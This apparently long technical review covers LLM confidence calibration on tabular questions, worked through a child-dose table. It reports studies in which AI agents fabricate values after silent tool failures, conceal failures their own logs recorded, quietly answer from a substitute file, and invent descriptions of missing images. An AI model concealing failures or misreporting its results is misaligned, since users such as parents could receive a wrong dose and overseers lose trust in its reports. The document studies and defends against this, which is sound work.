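Voss (2026), in *Calibrated Confidence Estimation for Tabular Question Answering*, compared five methods. None of them needs the model's token probabilities, which many commercial services don't provide. For the question about the single dose at 20 kg, they work like this:

1. **Asking for it.** The prompt requests an answer and a confidence from 0 to 100, and the model might reply with 300 and 95. This takes one call to the model.
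2. **Asking whether the answer is right.** After the model has answered, a second prompt asks whether the answer is correct, and the model's own estimate becomes the confidence. Researchers call this P(True).
3. **Sampling several answers.** The same prompt runs five times with some randomness in the choice of tokens. The confidence is the share of answers that match the most common one, so four answers of 300 and one of 1,200 give 0.8. The usual name is self-consistency.
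4. **Grouping samples by meaning.** This method, semantic entropy, puts samples with the same meaning into one group and measures how widely the samples spread over the groups.
5. **Format agreement.** The model answers once for each of several text formats, with no randomness, and the confidence is the share of formats that lead to the most common answer.

Semantic entropy turns the spread into a confidence with

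$$c = 1 - \frac{H}{\log_2 N}, \qquad H = -\sum_g p_g \log_2 p_g$$

Here N is the number of samples and p_g is the share of them in group g. If four of five samples give the answer 300 and the fifth gives 1,200, then H = 0.72 and the confidence is 0.69.

Voss grouped the samples by comparing their text after removing commas, currency signs and percent signs. This puts "1,200" and "1200" in one group, but "300" and "300 mg" would still be put in different groups, which would lower the confidence even though they are the same answer. When the answer is a single number, methods 3 and 4 use almost the same information, so they should give similar results.

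The formula for format agreement is

$$c = \frac{|\{k : a_k = a_{\text{maj}}\}|}{K}$$

K is the number of formats, a_k is the answer from format k, and a_maj is the most common answer. Voss used Markdown, HTML, JSON and CSV. If the first three yield 300 and CSV yields 1,200, the system returns 300 with a confidence of 3/4, or 0.75. If the counts were reversed, it would return 1,200 with the same confidence.

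### How sure models say they are

Voss tested five models on WikiTableQuestions (2,000 questions) and TableBench (836 harder questions that involve numerical reasoning, fact checking and data analysis). The table below shows the results for stated confidence on WikiTableQuestions, with the fourth column calculated from Voss's figures.

| Model | Answers right | Average stated confidence | Lowest possible average on wrong answers | AUROC |
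|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 76.2% | 99.5% | 98% | 0.522 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 69.3% | 98.5% | 95% | 0.543 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 69.0% | 98.5% | 95% | 0.523 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 65.6% | 95.5% | 87% | 0.664 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 65.5% | 88.9% | 68% | 0.812 |

Of 1,000 answers from GPT-4o, about 238 would be wrong, where its stated confidence implies 5.

The fourth column shows how little confidence could have fallen on wrong answers. GPT-4o's confidence averaged 99.5% overall, so even if it had given 100% to every right answer, its confidence in wrong answers must have averaged about 98%. Its AUROC of 0.522 means that checking its least confident answers first would find errors hardly any faster than checking at random.

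(Voss gives the number of questions for GPT-4o as 2,000, but a breakdown of how its answers were scored adds up to 495. The true number is probably about 500. That makes the accuracy uncertain by almost 4 points either way, which is far too little to explain a gap of 23.)

Gemini 2.5 Flash was the exception. It was as overconfident as GPT-4o, but its confidence was noticeably lower for its wrong answers. Voss suggested that Google's later training of the model may have caused this difference, but did not test this.

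When models stated their confidence on TableBench, none got more than 38% of the answers right. Stated confidence had an AUROC between 0.675 and 0.756, so it separated right answers from wrong ones better than it had for most models on the easier questions. The models were still badly overconfident, with an ECE between 0.32 and 0.64.

### Asking again, sampling and changing the format

The other four methods gave these AUROCs, with a dash where Voss reports no figure:

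| Model and test | Stated | Asked if right | Five samples | Grouped samples | Four formats |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B, WikiTableQuestions | 0.522 | 0.568 | 0.752 | 0.753 | 0.737 |
| Llama-3.3-70B, TableBench | 0.697 | 0.624 | 0.854 | 0.858 | 0.776 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, WikiTableQuestions | 0.812 | 0.507 | – | – | 0.776 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, TableBench | 0.756 | 0.423 | 0.814 | 0.814 | 0.794 |
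| GPT-4o-mini, WikiTableQuestions | 0.664 | 0.608 | – | – | 0.735 |
| GPT-4o-mini, TableBench | 0.747 | 0.699 | 0.828 | 0.829 | 0.776 |
| DeepSeek-V3, WikiTableQuestions | 0.543 | – | – | – | 0.753 |
| DeepSeek-V3, TableBench | 0.675 | 0.623 | – | – | 0.852 |
| GPT-4o, WikiTableQuestions | 0.522 | – | – | – | 0.782 |
| GPT-4o, TableBench | 0.723 | 0.768 | – | – | – |

Asking a model whether its answer was right usually made its confidence less reliable. For Gemini on TableBench, the AUROC fell below 0.5, meaning the model tended to give its wrong answers more confidence than its right ones. On WikiTableQuestions, asking this question lowered Gemini's average confidence to 51%, although 74.5% of its answers were right.

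In nearly every case, comparing several answers did better than having the model judge itself. Voss describes separate AUROC ranges for the two approaches, 0.42 to 0.76 when models judge themselves and 0.78 to 0.86 when a program compares answers. That is roughly true of TableBench, but on WikiTableQuestions the comparisons scored between 0.735 and 0.782, and Gemini's stated confidence beat its format agreement. A builder should therefore test stated confidence on the chosen model before ruling it out.

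The methods scored different sets of answers, which complicates the comparison. On WikiTableQuestions, Llama was right 69.0% of the time when it stated a confidence, 69.6% when Voss took the most common answer across formats, and 80.4% when he took the most common of five samples. The sampling prompt did not ask for a confidence, so sampling may not account for the whole difference. If the 80.4% figure holds up, sampling removed over a third of Llama's errors, which may help a user more than a better confidence score would. On TableBench, the gain was also large for Llama (9.5 points) but under 2 points for Gemini and GPT-4o-mini.

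Format agreement brought confidence much closer to accuracy. Across the five models on WikiTableQuestions, ECE fell from 0.23–0.30 to 0.09–0.17. More than 85% of answers were right when all four formats agreed, compared with less than 40% when fewer than three did.

Even full agreement between formats leaves many errors. DeepSeek-V3 gave the same answer in all four formats on 60.7% of the WikiTableQuestions questions. If 85% of those answers were right, 91 of the 607 unanimous answers per 1,000 questions would be wrong. With format agreement, DeepSeek gave about 277 wrong answers per 1,000 in total, so up to a third of its errors could have been unanimous.

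Voss presents format agreement as 20% cheaper than sampling because it needs four calls instead of five. That holds only if every call costs the same, but HTML prompts use many tokens. By Qiu and colleagues' token counts for a small database, one prompt in each of the four formats takes 25,380 tokens in total. Five Markdown prompts take 27,000, but five CSV prompts take only 18,650, so sampling with CSV would be cheaper.

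Using three formats instead of four saves money and lowers the AUROC only modestly. For Llama, the AUROC was 0.737 with four formats, 0.716 with three and 0.671 with two. Combining four formats with five samples raised it to 0.807 on a held-out half of the questions, where neither method alone exceeded 0.742. This suggests that the two methods catch partly different errors, though nine calls per question is a lot for a simple lookup.

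### Do the results apply to simple lookups?

Many WikiTableQuestions questions are not lookups, so low scores could mean only that models fail to detect arithmetic errors. To check this, Voss sorted the questions by keyword. Of the 1,985 questions sorted for Llama, 883 involved counting or adding and 443 were lookups.

On the lookups, Llama got 74.7% right while stating its confidence, but the AUROC was 0.537, so stated confidence was almost useless here too. Format agreement raised the AUROC to 0.733. These lookup results are the most relevant to a dose table, but they come from one model and about 112 wrong answers. Keywords are also a crude way to find lookups, since a question with no counting word may still need several steps. Voss did not sort the wrong answers by row and column, so it is unknown whether confidence falls more for a dose from the wrong row than for one from the wrong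 column.

Other weaknesses affect all of Voss's results:

- The models are old by the standards of late 2026, and WikiTableQuestions was almost certainly in their training data.
- The scoring accepts a number within 1% of the reference, so a dose of 302 mg would count as 300. With stricter scoring, however, Llama's AUROCs hardly changed.
- Voss worked alone, and some of the figures don't match. One table gives Llama's accuracy with format agreement as 69.6% and another gives 72.0%.

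These problems are too small to overturn the main finding that most of the models were nearly certain of their wrong answers.

### Are models more overconfident about tables than about prose?

Voss says language models are worse calibrated on tables than on text questions, contrasting a "smooth" expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.35 to 0.64 on tables with 0.10 to 0.15 on text. For the text range, Voss cites *Can LLMs Express Their Uncertainty?* (Xiong, Hu and colleagues, 2023), but that paper's results do not support it.

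Xiong and colleagues asked five models for their confidence on questions about arithmetic, common sense, law and similar subjects. With a plain request for confidence, the average ECE was 0.18 for GPT-4 and between 0.38 and 0.52 for the other four. GPT-4 reached averages of 0.07 to 0.15 only when the researchers sampled several answers and combined them. These are the fairer figures to set beside Voss's results for stated confidence:

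| Source | Models | Average ECE of stated confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Xiong and colleagues, text questions | GPT-4 | 0.18 |
| Xiong and colleagues, text questions | GPT-3.5, LLaMA 2, Vicuna, GPT-3 | 0.38 to 0.52 |
| Voss, WikiTableQuestions | five models | 0.23 to 0.30 |

Results on the table questions fall between those of GPT-4 and the weaker models. The AUROCs also overlap, since GPT-4 averaged 0.627 on text and the other models averaged between 0.51 and 0.56.

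Voss's smooth ECE figures are a different measure from the ordinary ECE that Xiong and colleagues used. *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (2025) explains that smooth ECE replaces the bins with a weighted average over nearby confidences. This average can't exceed the mean distance between confidence and outcome, where a right answer counts as 1 and a wrong one as 0. For GPT-4o that distance is at most 0.24, yet Voss reports a smooth ECE of 0.345. The smooth figures therefore probably contain a mistake, and the ordinary ECE of 0.234 is safer to use.

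Nobody seems to have shown that models are more overconfident about tables than about prose. A proper comparison would put the same facts into a table and into sentences, and ask the same models the same questions about both.

### Recalibrating with table size and question type

If a model is right 69% of the time and claims 98.5%, an obvious remedy is to lower its numbers. Platt scaling does this by fitting a curve to answers that people have already checked. Voss extended it with facts about the table and the question:

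$$P(\text{correct}) = \sigma(w_0 c + w_1 x_1 + \dots + w_n x_n + b), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Here c is the stated confidence, and the x's include the number of rows and columns, the column types, the question length, and words that suggest an operation such as counting. Fitting determines the w's and b. Ordinary Platt scaling leaves out the x's.

Voss fitted the curves on half of Llama's answers and tested them on the other half:

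| Information used | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence, unchanged | 0.315 | 0.518 |
| Stated confidence, rescaled | 0.032 | 0.518 |
| The same, plus table size | 0.031 | 0.588 |
| The same, plus length and type of question | 0.034 | 0.596 |
| All of these, plus column types | 0.031 | 0.619 |

Rescaling almost removed the overconfidence, but it couldn't improve the AUROC because it keeps the answers in the same order of confidence. The extra facts helped a little. Llama was wrong more often on large tables and on questions that required an operation, and the fitted curve lowered its confidence in those cases.

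Recalibrating confidence with facts about the input predates current chatbots. In *How Can We Know When Language Models Know?*, Jiang, Araki and colleagues (2020) combined token probabilities with features such as question length to correct the confidence of three early language models, T5, BART and GPT-2.

Questions about the dose table all involve the same table size and can differ by a single number. If the model states 95% confidence in both a correct answer of 300 at 20 kg and a wrong answer of 600 at 30 kg, this kind of recalibration will also give both answers the same confidence. Table size and question type can show which tables deserve more checking, but they can't identify the misread cell.

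### Results for newer models

Nobody appears to have repeated Voss's comparison on the leading models of late 2026. The nearest evidence comes from *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (Sánchez, 2026), which gave models search tools and a folder of invented financial documents. Each model answered 41 questions three times. The questions were harder than a lookup because each needed two to five linked steps.

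With only the relevant documents in the folder, GPT-5.6 Sol gave all 123 of its answers a confidence of at least 90%. Its average confidence was 98.5%, but only 82.9% of the answers were right. Claude Fable 5's confidence matched its accuracy much more closely. It gave 97 answers a confidence of 90% or more, averaging 94.5%, and 94.8% of them were right. Of the 20 answers it placed in the 80s, 65% were right. Ranking its answers by these broad bands alone gives an AUROC of roughly 0.72, so its less confident answers do seem more likely to be wrong.

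The scoring makes the models look more overconfident than they are. Sánchez later found that the scoring program had marked some right answers wrong because of how they were written, such as $8.4M where the reference had $8.4 million. When the folder also held irrelevant documents, six models had stated a confidence of 80 or more for 72% of their answers marked wrong. Provisionally correcting the scoring lowered that to about 50%.

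Sánchez also asked simpler questions about images of charts and tables. Gemini 3.1 Pro was right 84.3% of the time but stated an average confidence of 97.8%. The other five models were right 94% to 97% of the time, with average confidences from 89% to 98%. Oddly, Gemini did worse on one-step questions (67.6%) than on two-step questions (92.6%), which may reflect something peculiar to the 34 one-step questions.

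The same Gemini model did very well in *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Yang and colleagues, 2026), which tested 15 models on 200 multiple-choice questions about mathematics, spatial puzzles, exact words from well-known books and facts that a model could hardly know. *ConfidenceBench* used the Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, so lower is better. Claude Opus 4.6 and a preview version of Gemini 3.1 Pro shared the best score, 0.103. Five models did worse than 0.1875, the score for guessing at random and stating 25% every time. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, one of the newest models, was last with 0.367.

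Good calibration on one kind of question evidently doesn't guarantee it on another. The Brier score also rewards accuracy, so it doesn't measure only whether a model recognises its mistakes. *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues, 2026) reports an AUROC of 0.714 for ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra's predictions of its own success on 87 open problems in geometry. Newer models can therefore predict their own errors to some extent, but builders who need this ability for tables will have to test it there.

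### Token probabilities

A model's token probabilities might show uncertainty that its stated confidence does not. Voss did not test them, but Kumar (2026), in *Beyond Logprobs*, tested them with GPT-4o, which extracted fields such as dates, tax numbers and amounts from invoices. About a quarter of the extracted values were wrong.

| Method | AUROC | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| Average token probability | 0.705 | 0.245 |
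| Stated confidence | 0.692 | 0.163 |
| Agreement among five samples | 0.744 | 0.075 |

The test set had only 267 fields, too few to conclude much from the small differences in AUROC. Token probabilities were not clearly better than asking the model how confident it was.

A trained classifier did better. When Kumar gave it several statistics about the token probabilities, such as the lowest one in the answer, instead of just the average, the AUROC rose to 0.880. This improvement is plausible because averaging over all of a number's tokens can hide a single doubtful digit. The classifier requires access to the probabilities and more than a thousand checked examples.

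Token probabilities also depend on wording. In an example from Jiang and colleagues, a model assigned a probability of 0.04 to the right answer, "devoted", and 0.94 to "dedicated", which means much the same. Kim and Kang kept the question and answer fixed and changed only the context in which they read the token probabilities. That change could affect whether token probabilities or stated confidence looked better, so a comparison from a single set-up may be unreliable.

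### Has anyone changed only the format?

The most direct test would be to ask a model the same question about the same table in several formats and record its stated confidence each time. Nobody appears to have published such results. Voss asked the model to state its confidence with every format, so the numbers may exist, but the paper does not report them by format.

An AUROC compares answers to different questions, so a model could have a good AUROC by giving low confidence to hard questions, even if its confidence doesn't fall when it misreads a cell. Suppose a model correctly answers 300 from a Markdown table but misreads the CSV version and answers 1,200. Its confidence has responded to the misreading if it states 95% for the first answer and 60% for the second, but not if it states 95% for both. Averaging this difference over many questions that the model gets right in one format and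 wrong in another would show whether its confidence generally falls when it misreads a table.

Two studies varied the prompt in other ways, but neither used tables in different formats. *Look It Up* (2025) reworded the request for confidence on 100 questions and found that the confidences GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet gave under the two wordings were closely correlated (0.84 to 0.88). *From Causal Plausibility to Causal Reliability* (2026) found that, on questions about cause and effect, changing the style of the prompt could bring confidence closer to accuracy without making it better at separating right answers from wrong ones. Agreement across five prompts was informative for only some models and datasets.

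Changing the table format often changed the answer in Voss's experiments. Averaged over the models, pairs of formats led to the same answer between 68% and 73% of the time, although differences in wording may explain some of the mismatches.

Newer models' answers may vary less between formats, which would make format agreement less useful. Ahsan and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash 700 questions with each table in HTML, LaTeX and Markdown. GPT-5.2 scored between 57.3% and 58.0%, and Gemini between 65.0% and 65.7%. Scores this close could mean that each model gave nearly identical answers in every format, or that it made different mistakes that happened to balance out. If the answers were nearly identical, most of the wrong ones would be the same in all three formats.

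### Errors that look the same in every format

Format agreement can detect only errors that depend on the format. Suppose a smudge on the page makes the converter read 300 as 350. The system then writes 350 into the Markdown, HTML, JSON and CSV versions. The model reads all four correctly and answers 350 each time, so the confidence is 1. Sampling gives the same result, because the table contains 350 every time.

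Here is how format agreement would respond to several errors in the dose table. The answers are invented.

| What went wrong | Answers from the four formats | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The model miscounts columns in CSV | 300, 300, 300, 1,200 | 300 with confidence 0.75 |
| The model miscounts in Markdown, HTML and CSV | 1,200, 1,200, 300, 1,200 | 1,200 with confidence 0.75 |
| The converter changes 300 to 350 | 350, 350, 350, 350 | 350 with confidence 1 |
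| The model recalls 250 from an old edition every time | 250, 250, 250, 250 | 250 with confidence 1 |

The case in the second row is a risk because Markdown, HTML and CSV share a weakness when tables are wide, so the answers from those three formats can outvote the answer from JSON. Replacing one of the three with column-major text might make the votes more independent, though Voss did not try it.

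Kumar similarly argues that token probabilities can miss errors that arise before the model reads the text. These probabilities measure the model's confidence in the text it writes, but many extraction errors come from blurred print or bad character recognition, which the model can't detect from the text. A classifier that used only signals from the character recognition reached an AUROC of 0.896, compared with 0.744 for agreement among five samples. Combining all the signals raised the AUROC to 0.928.

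However, Kumar's reported accuracy of 99.1% on the 80% of fields with the highest confidence can't be right. Only about 73% of all fields were correct, so even a perfect ranking could reach no more than 92% on that share. The AUROCs may still be sound, but they need independent confirmation.

A confidence figure for a dose must therefore also cover the steps before serialisation. The converter's confidence in each number should stay attached to that number in the index, so that a doubtful 350 still counts as doubtful even when the model reads it correctly. A system could also measure format agreement across two separate conversions of the page. If one conversion contains 300 and the other 350, and the model reads both correctly in all four formats, the eight answers split evenly and the confidence drops from 1 to 0.5.

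## Reporting a failed extraction when safety depends on the answer

If two text conversions of a page from a guide disagree about a dose, a system can pick one of the numbers and present it as the guide's figure. Models often do something similar when they have nothing reliable to report. The remedy depends partly on whether the model failed to detect the problem or detected it and left it out of the reply.

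### Four kinds of bad answer

Suppose a parent asks for the single dose at 20 kg, which should be 300 mg. A reply can fail in four ways:

- In a sincere misreading, the table is intact, but the model takes 1,200 from the next column and reports it as the single dose.
- A model can express confidence that the evidence does not support. If a converter loses the line through an old dose, the cell reads `250 300`, and the model may give 250 as if there were no doubt.
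- A model can supply a value although the source is unreadable. The cell contains `#Zx!!`, and the model answers 275.
- A model can conceal a known failure. Its working notes record that it found no dose, but the reply gives 275 as the guide's figure.

Researchers disagree about which of these count as dishonest. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) defines deception as a reply that misrepresents the model's actions or internal reasoning. *Fabrication After Tool Failure* (Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues, 2026) ignores the reasoning and compares the reply with what a tool returned. It classes a reply as dishonest if the reply gives an unsupported value without a warning or declines for a false reason, such as an invented policy.

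Guo, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?*, define deception by an inequality:

$$\Phi(R_f, g) > \Phi(\tau, g)$$

Here g is the user's goal, τ is the full record of what the model did, and R_f is its final report. Φ is 1 for success and 0 for failure, so deception means the report looks successful although the run failed.

| Kind of answer | OpenAI | Sethi and colleagues | Guo, Liu and colleagues |
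|---|---|---|---|
| Sincere misreading | no | outside their test | yes, read literally |
| Unsupported confidence | if the reasoning was less sure than the reply | if the tool's output can't support the value | if the value is wrong |
| Value from an unreadable source | if the reasoning registered the problem | yes | yes |
| Concealed failure | yes | yes | yes |

The "yes" for a sincere misreading is probably unintended. Guo, Liu and colleagues checked something narrower in their experiments, mainly whether the report mentioned the failure or disclosed where the answer came from.

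Anthropic separates intention from error more explicitly. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 scores intentional deception of users separately from misrepresenting the contents of files or tool outputs, although it groups both under dishonesty. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a third-party summary of Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, lists calibration, including not guessing when confidence is low, as part of honesty. By that standard, a model that expresses unsupported confidence fails at honesty even if it hides nothing.

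### When a tool reports success and returns nothing usable

Sethi and colleagues wrote 1,024 questions about 16 kinds of invented internal system, such as bank accounts, stock levels and laboratory results. Each question required an exact value that the model could get only from a tool. The model had to call the tool, which always returned something unusable. The tool reported an error in two of the eight types of failure and reported success in the other six.

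The main analysis excludes 336 questions because the tool was never meant to provide the requested value, so a refusal that gave this reason would have been accurate. On the other 688, Gemini 2.5 Flash gave dishonest responses 14.10% of the time, and almost all of these were unsupported values. Removing the prompt's instruction to base the answer on the value the tool returned lowered the rate only to 10.17%.

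The rates for each type of failure are below, with invented equivalents for the dose table.

| What the tool returned | Dishonest responses | Similar failure in the dose table |
|---|---|---|
| "Success", with `[REDACTED]` instead of the value | 45.3% | The cell reads "see note 3", and the note is missing |
| "Success", with a corrupted value | 23.3% | The cell reads `3#0` |
| "Success", with outdated data | 18.6% | The table comes from an old edition |
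| "Success", without the needed field | 14.0% | The single-dose column is missing |
| "Success", with an empty result | 8.1% | The cell is blank |
| "Success", cut off before the value | 3.5% | The text stops after the 10 kg row |
| A server error | 0.0% | The converter crashes and reports it |
| A timeout | 0.0% | The converter runs out of time and reports it |

Each rate comes from 86 questions. There were no dishonest responses to the 172 questions where the tool reported either type of error, which is compatible with a true rate of up to 1.7%. When the tool reported success, the average rate of dishonest responses was 18.8%.

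The 45.3% fabrication rate that Sethi and colleagues report includes both invented figures and replies that repeat the unusable content as the answer. A reply that the balance is "[REDACTED]" is useless, but few people would mistake it for a number. They don't report separate rates for the two, so it is unclear how often a user would have received a believable false value.

The main results also come from a single model that is now fairly old. A larger model from the same family judged the responses, and the researchers compared its judgments with a person's on only 30 of them. Like the main model, three other models gave unsupported values more often when the prompt told them to rely on the tool.

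### Why a damaged table looks like a success

Most damaged tables resemble the cases in which the tool reported success, because a converter that puts a dose in the wrong column usually finishes normally. A damaged table can be even harder to handle than the failures in this experiment. A placeholder or a string such as `#Zx!!` looks wrong, but a 350 that should be 300 can look like a normal value. Training the model to be more honest would not prevent it from reporting that value, because nothing in the table shows that the number is wrong.

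The software around the model therefore has to detect the damage and report it. Sethi and colleagues suggest catching silent failures before the table reaches the model, though they haven't tested the idea. If the dose table failed a consistency check, the software would send the model an error status instead of the table.

Removing a doubtful number from the prompt would be safer than leaving it in with a warning, because a model can't copy a number it never received. Models given tables with marked errors did hardly better than with unmarked ones.

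### When a model knows about the error and answers anyway

A clear error message may not solve the problem, despite the zeros in the table. Guo, Liu and colleagues tested agents using 11 models from 2025 or earlier on 200 tasks. In one group of tasks, they disabled the tools for reading the file that contained the answer. On average, the agents failed to report this 62.5% of the time. GPT-4.1 had the lowest failure rate, at 27.5%, and Kimi-K2 had the highest, at 97.5%.

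Some logs show that the agent had registered the failure. In one case, an agent could not find the dose of the blood thinner Xarelto. The log contained "Dose found: None", but the agent gave a specific dose with a plausible explanation. This is the clearest kind of concealment, because the log contradicts the reply.

The agent software probably doesn't explain the difference between the two studies. Guo, Liu and colleagues used the smolagents framework, and Sethi and colleagues still found no dishonest responses to reported errors with the smolagents prompt.

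The required answer format partly explains why the models left these failures unreported. Many of the tasks with unreadable or irrelevant files required a fixed format, such as one option from a list. Without that requirement, the share of unreported failures fell from 87.5% to 47.5% for DeepSeek-V3.1-Terminus, from 87.5% to 52.5% for GLM-4.5 and from 95.0% to 72.5% for Kimi-K2.

Another likely reason is that some of the answers were easier to guess. A typical dose of a well-known medicine may appear in a model's training data, whereas the balance of an invented bank account can't. If so, a real dosing system is closer to the study with the worse result, and a builder shouldn't expect an error message to bring the rate to zero.

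In another group of tasks, the requested file was unreadable, but a readable file with a similar name was in the same folder. Agents answered from the second file without mentioning the switch 53.6% of the time. If a dosing system with several versions of a guide did the same, it could give a parent the volume for the wrong strength.

### Questions about missing images

Tests with missing images recreate the same situation, although they don't involve tables either. The user asks about a source that never reached the model, and no error message indicates that it is missing.

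In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) removed the images from visual questions in 20 categories. The models they tested, including GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, confidently described the missing images more than 60% of the time on average. With the kind of extra instructions evaluators often add, most models did so 90% to 100% of the time.

When the researchers repeatedly asked Gemini 3 Pro for diagnoses from scans and photographs that were missing, it often named serious conditions such as melanoma or a heart attack. A made-up answer therefore may not be cautious or typical, and the same could be true of a made-up dose.

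OpenAI ran a similar test with CharXiv, a set of questions about charts, after removing every image. It classified 87% of o3's responses as deceptive, compared with 9% of GPT-5's. In a test with a broken browsing tool, the rates were 61% and 11%. OpenAI had trained GPT-5 on tasks with missing inputs and broken tools, and rewarded it for admitting that it couldn't complete them.

The improvement did not last. OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) gives these rates for two later models:

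| Test | GPT-5.1 Thinking | GPT-5.2 Thinking |
|---|---|---|
| Missing image, strict answer format | 34.3% | 88.8% |
| Missing image, lenient answer format | 34.1% | 54.0% |
| Every call to the browsing tool returns an error | 9.4% | 9.1% |

OpenAI attributes part of the increase to prompts that demanded a strict format, such as a single integer, which GPT-5.2 followed instead of reporting that the image was missing. Strict formats can't explain the whole increase, because the rate also rose with lenient ones. The rate for broken tools hardly changed, which again suggests that models report a failure more reliably when they receive an error message.

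Newer Anthropic models seem less likely to invent missing inputs on a related test. *Honesty & Hallucinations* reports that Claude Mythos Preview invented nothing in 93.8% of 500 prompts with missing attachments or unfilled placeholders, compared with 80.8% for the best earlier Claude model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 reports that the new model invents inputs less often than its predecessors.

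The tests use different prompts and scoring, so readers can't use their rates to rank companies. None of the tests measures how often a model misreads a table of doses, chemical exposure limits or equipment ratings.

### Is a value from an unreadable source a lie?

It can reasonably be called a plain error rather than a lie. In ordinary use, lying means saying something one believes to be false, usually to mislead. A model that treats `[REDACTED]` as a field's content and passes it on may have no such belief. If Gemini 2.5 Flash had a general tendency to hide failures, it would probably also hide timeouts and server errors, but it reported those honestly every time.

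Asadi and colleagues similarly found that models did worse on visual questions when the prompt told them there was no image and asked them to guess than when the image was missing without comment. The researchers take this as a sign that, without a warning, a model proceeds as if it had received the image. Such a model is mistaken about its input rather than concealing what it knows.

When Sethi and colleagues told the model to write `retrieval_status: OK` or `retrieval_status: FAILED` before its answer, the rate of dishonest responses fell from 14.10% to 0.87%. The model could therefore usually recognise the failure when it had to check. But the instruction also listed what counted as unusable, including null values and redacted placeholders, so some of the improvement may have come from that list.

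Most people would blame a pharmacist who gave a dose without reading the label, even if the pharmacist wasn't lying. Telling a parent that a dose comes from the guide implies that someone or something read it there. If the table cell was unreadable, that implication is false even if the number is correct.

Without a record of the model's reasoning, it is safer to call a wrong reply an error than deception, because the reply alone can't show that it contradicts the model's reasoning. OpenAI's definition of deception refers to that reasoning. Its missing-image test, as the GPT-5.2 card describes it, measures only whether the model attempts an answer, so a high rate doesn't show how often the model had detected that the image was missing.

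The parent receives the same wrong dose in either case, but the builder needs a different fix for each. A clear error status can help a model that didn't detect the failure. If the logs show that the model received the error and still gave a number, the builder needs a rule in code that blocks the number.

### When the chance of error is low enough

Suppose that a wrong dose costs 50 times as much as referring the parent to a pharmacist. Let p be the chance that the system's answer is wrong. If a referral costs 1, answering has an expected cost of 50p, so the system should answer only when

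$$50p < 1, \qquad \text{that is,} \qquad p < \frac{1}{50} = 2\%$$

If a wrong answer is 50 times as bad as a referral, answering is the better choice only when the answer is more than 98% likely to be right. Full agreement between four text formats falls well short of this. In Voss's experiments, just over 85% of the answers on which all four agreed were right. At 86%, the chance of error is 14%, so the expected loss from answering is 0.14 × 50 = 7 times the loss from a referral.

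Those experiments used older models and many questions harder than a dose lookup, so a current system may well do better on a small table. The builder has to show this with a test, even if the system states 98% confidence in its answers. To rule out an error rate of 2% or more with 95% confidence, the test needs 149 answers with no errors, or 236 with one error. It should count only the questions that the system answers rather than declines, since those are the answers parents will rely on.

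The figure of 50 is an assumption, and someone with medical knowledge should set it for each medicine. If a wrong dose is 1,000 times as bad as a referral, the limit falls to 0.1%.

A single figure also gives wrong answers of 310 mg and 1,200 mg the same cost. With a cost C_k and a probability p_k for each possible error, the system should answer only when

$$\sum_k p_k C_k < 1$$

If the wrong answer 1,200 has a 1% chance and a loss of 200, that error alone adds 2 to the expected loss. The system should then refer the parent, even though the chance of error is below 2%.

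Referral can go wrong too. A parent who can't reach a pharmacist at night may guess the dose. If q is the chance that a referral ends in a wrong dose, its expected cost is 1 + 50q, and the limit becomes

$$p < 2\% + q$$

If q is 3%, the system should answer when the chance of error is below 5%. So a system for a hospital ward, where a pharmacist is always available, can reasonably be stricter than one for parents at home.

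### What an honest reply contains

A useful answer gives the value with its unit, the row and column it came from, the edition, the strength of the medicine, and the check the system made. A parent or pharmacist can then compare the answer with the printed page in a few seconds, which they couldn't do with "300 mg" alone.

When the system returns no value, it needs to report why. *MuninAI* (Fischer, Meiler and Elgeti, 2026) describes an assistant for scientific papers that returns different codes for different failures. The code `not_found` means the program read the document and the answer wasn't there, while `extraction_failed` means it found the document but couldn't read it. Other codes cover requests that match several documents, documents outside the part of the collection being searched, and documents the system can't obtain.

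For the dose table, the replies might look like this:

| Situation | Reply to the parent |
|---|---|
| Value found | Single dose at 20 kg: 300 mg. Source: medicine X, 30 mg/ml, current edition, row "20 kg", column "Single dose (mg)". A second conversion of the page gave the same value. |
| Not in the table | The table has rows for 10, 20, 30 and 40 kg, but none for 22 kg. Please ask a pharmacist. |
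| Table unreadable | This copy of the table is damaged at the single dose for 20 kg. The printed guide may still show it. Please check the guide or ask a pharmacist. |

A system can mislead a parent without giving any number if it confuses a value missing from its copy of a table with one that was never in the original. If a converter drops the 20 kg row and the system replies that the guide has no dose for 20 kg, the parent may conclude that the medicine is unsuitable for the child. A table that has lost a row can look complete, so the system should reply "not in the table" only when a check against the original page shows that all the rows are present. Otherwise it should say that the value is missing from its copy.

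The format that the model fills in needs room for these outcomes. A field that accepts only a number leaves no way to report a failure, and strict formats made the problem worse in two of the studies above. A record like this one avoids the trap:

```
{"status": "table_unreadable", "value": null, "unit": "mg",
 "row": "20 kg", "column": "Single dose (mg)",
 "check": "ratio to weight failed"}
```

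The explicit `null` is deliberate. Fischer and colleagues argue that a model tends to treat a missing field as "not applicable", whereas a null indicates that the value is unknown and should not be guessed.

A model asked to quote its source can still misread it. Munin's reading program must quote the exact sentence that supports its answer or return `not_found`. In about 9% of the answers it gave, it quoted a real sentence but misinterpreted it. A model could likewise quote the 20 kg row of the dose table correctly but report 1,200 as the single dose. Code should therefore look up the named row and column and confirm that the cell contains the reported value.

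Code should also control what happens after a failure. If the status isn't `ok`, the program can delete any number in the reply and show a message that a person wrote in advance. Sethi and colleagues saw replies in which the model correctly declared a failure but gave a false reason for it, and a prewritten message prevents that.

A reply without a status line should count as a failure, because in tests 46% to 49% of such replies contained a fabrication. Some errors will remain even with the line. Adding it to the prompts of three existing agent frameworks still left 3.6% to 6.1% of responses dishonest.

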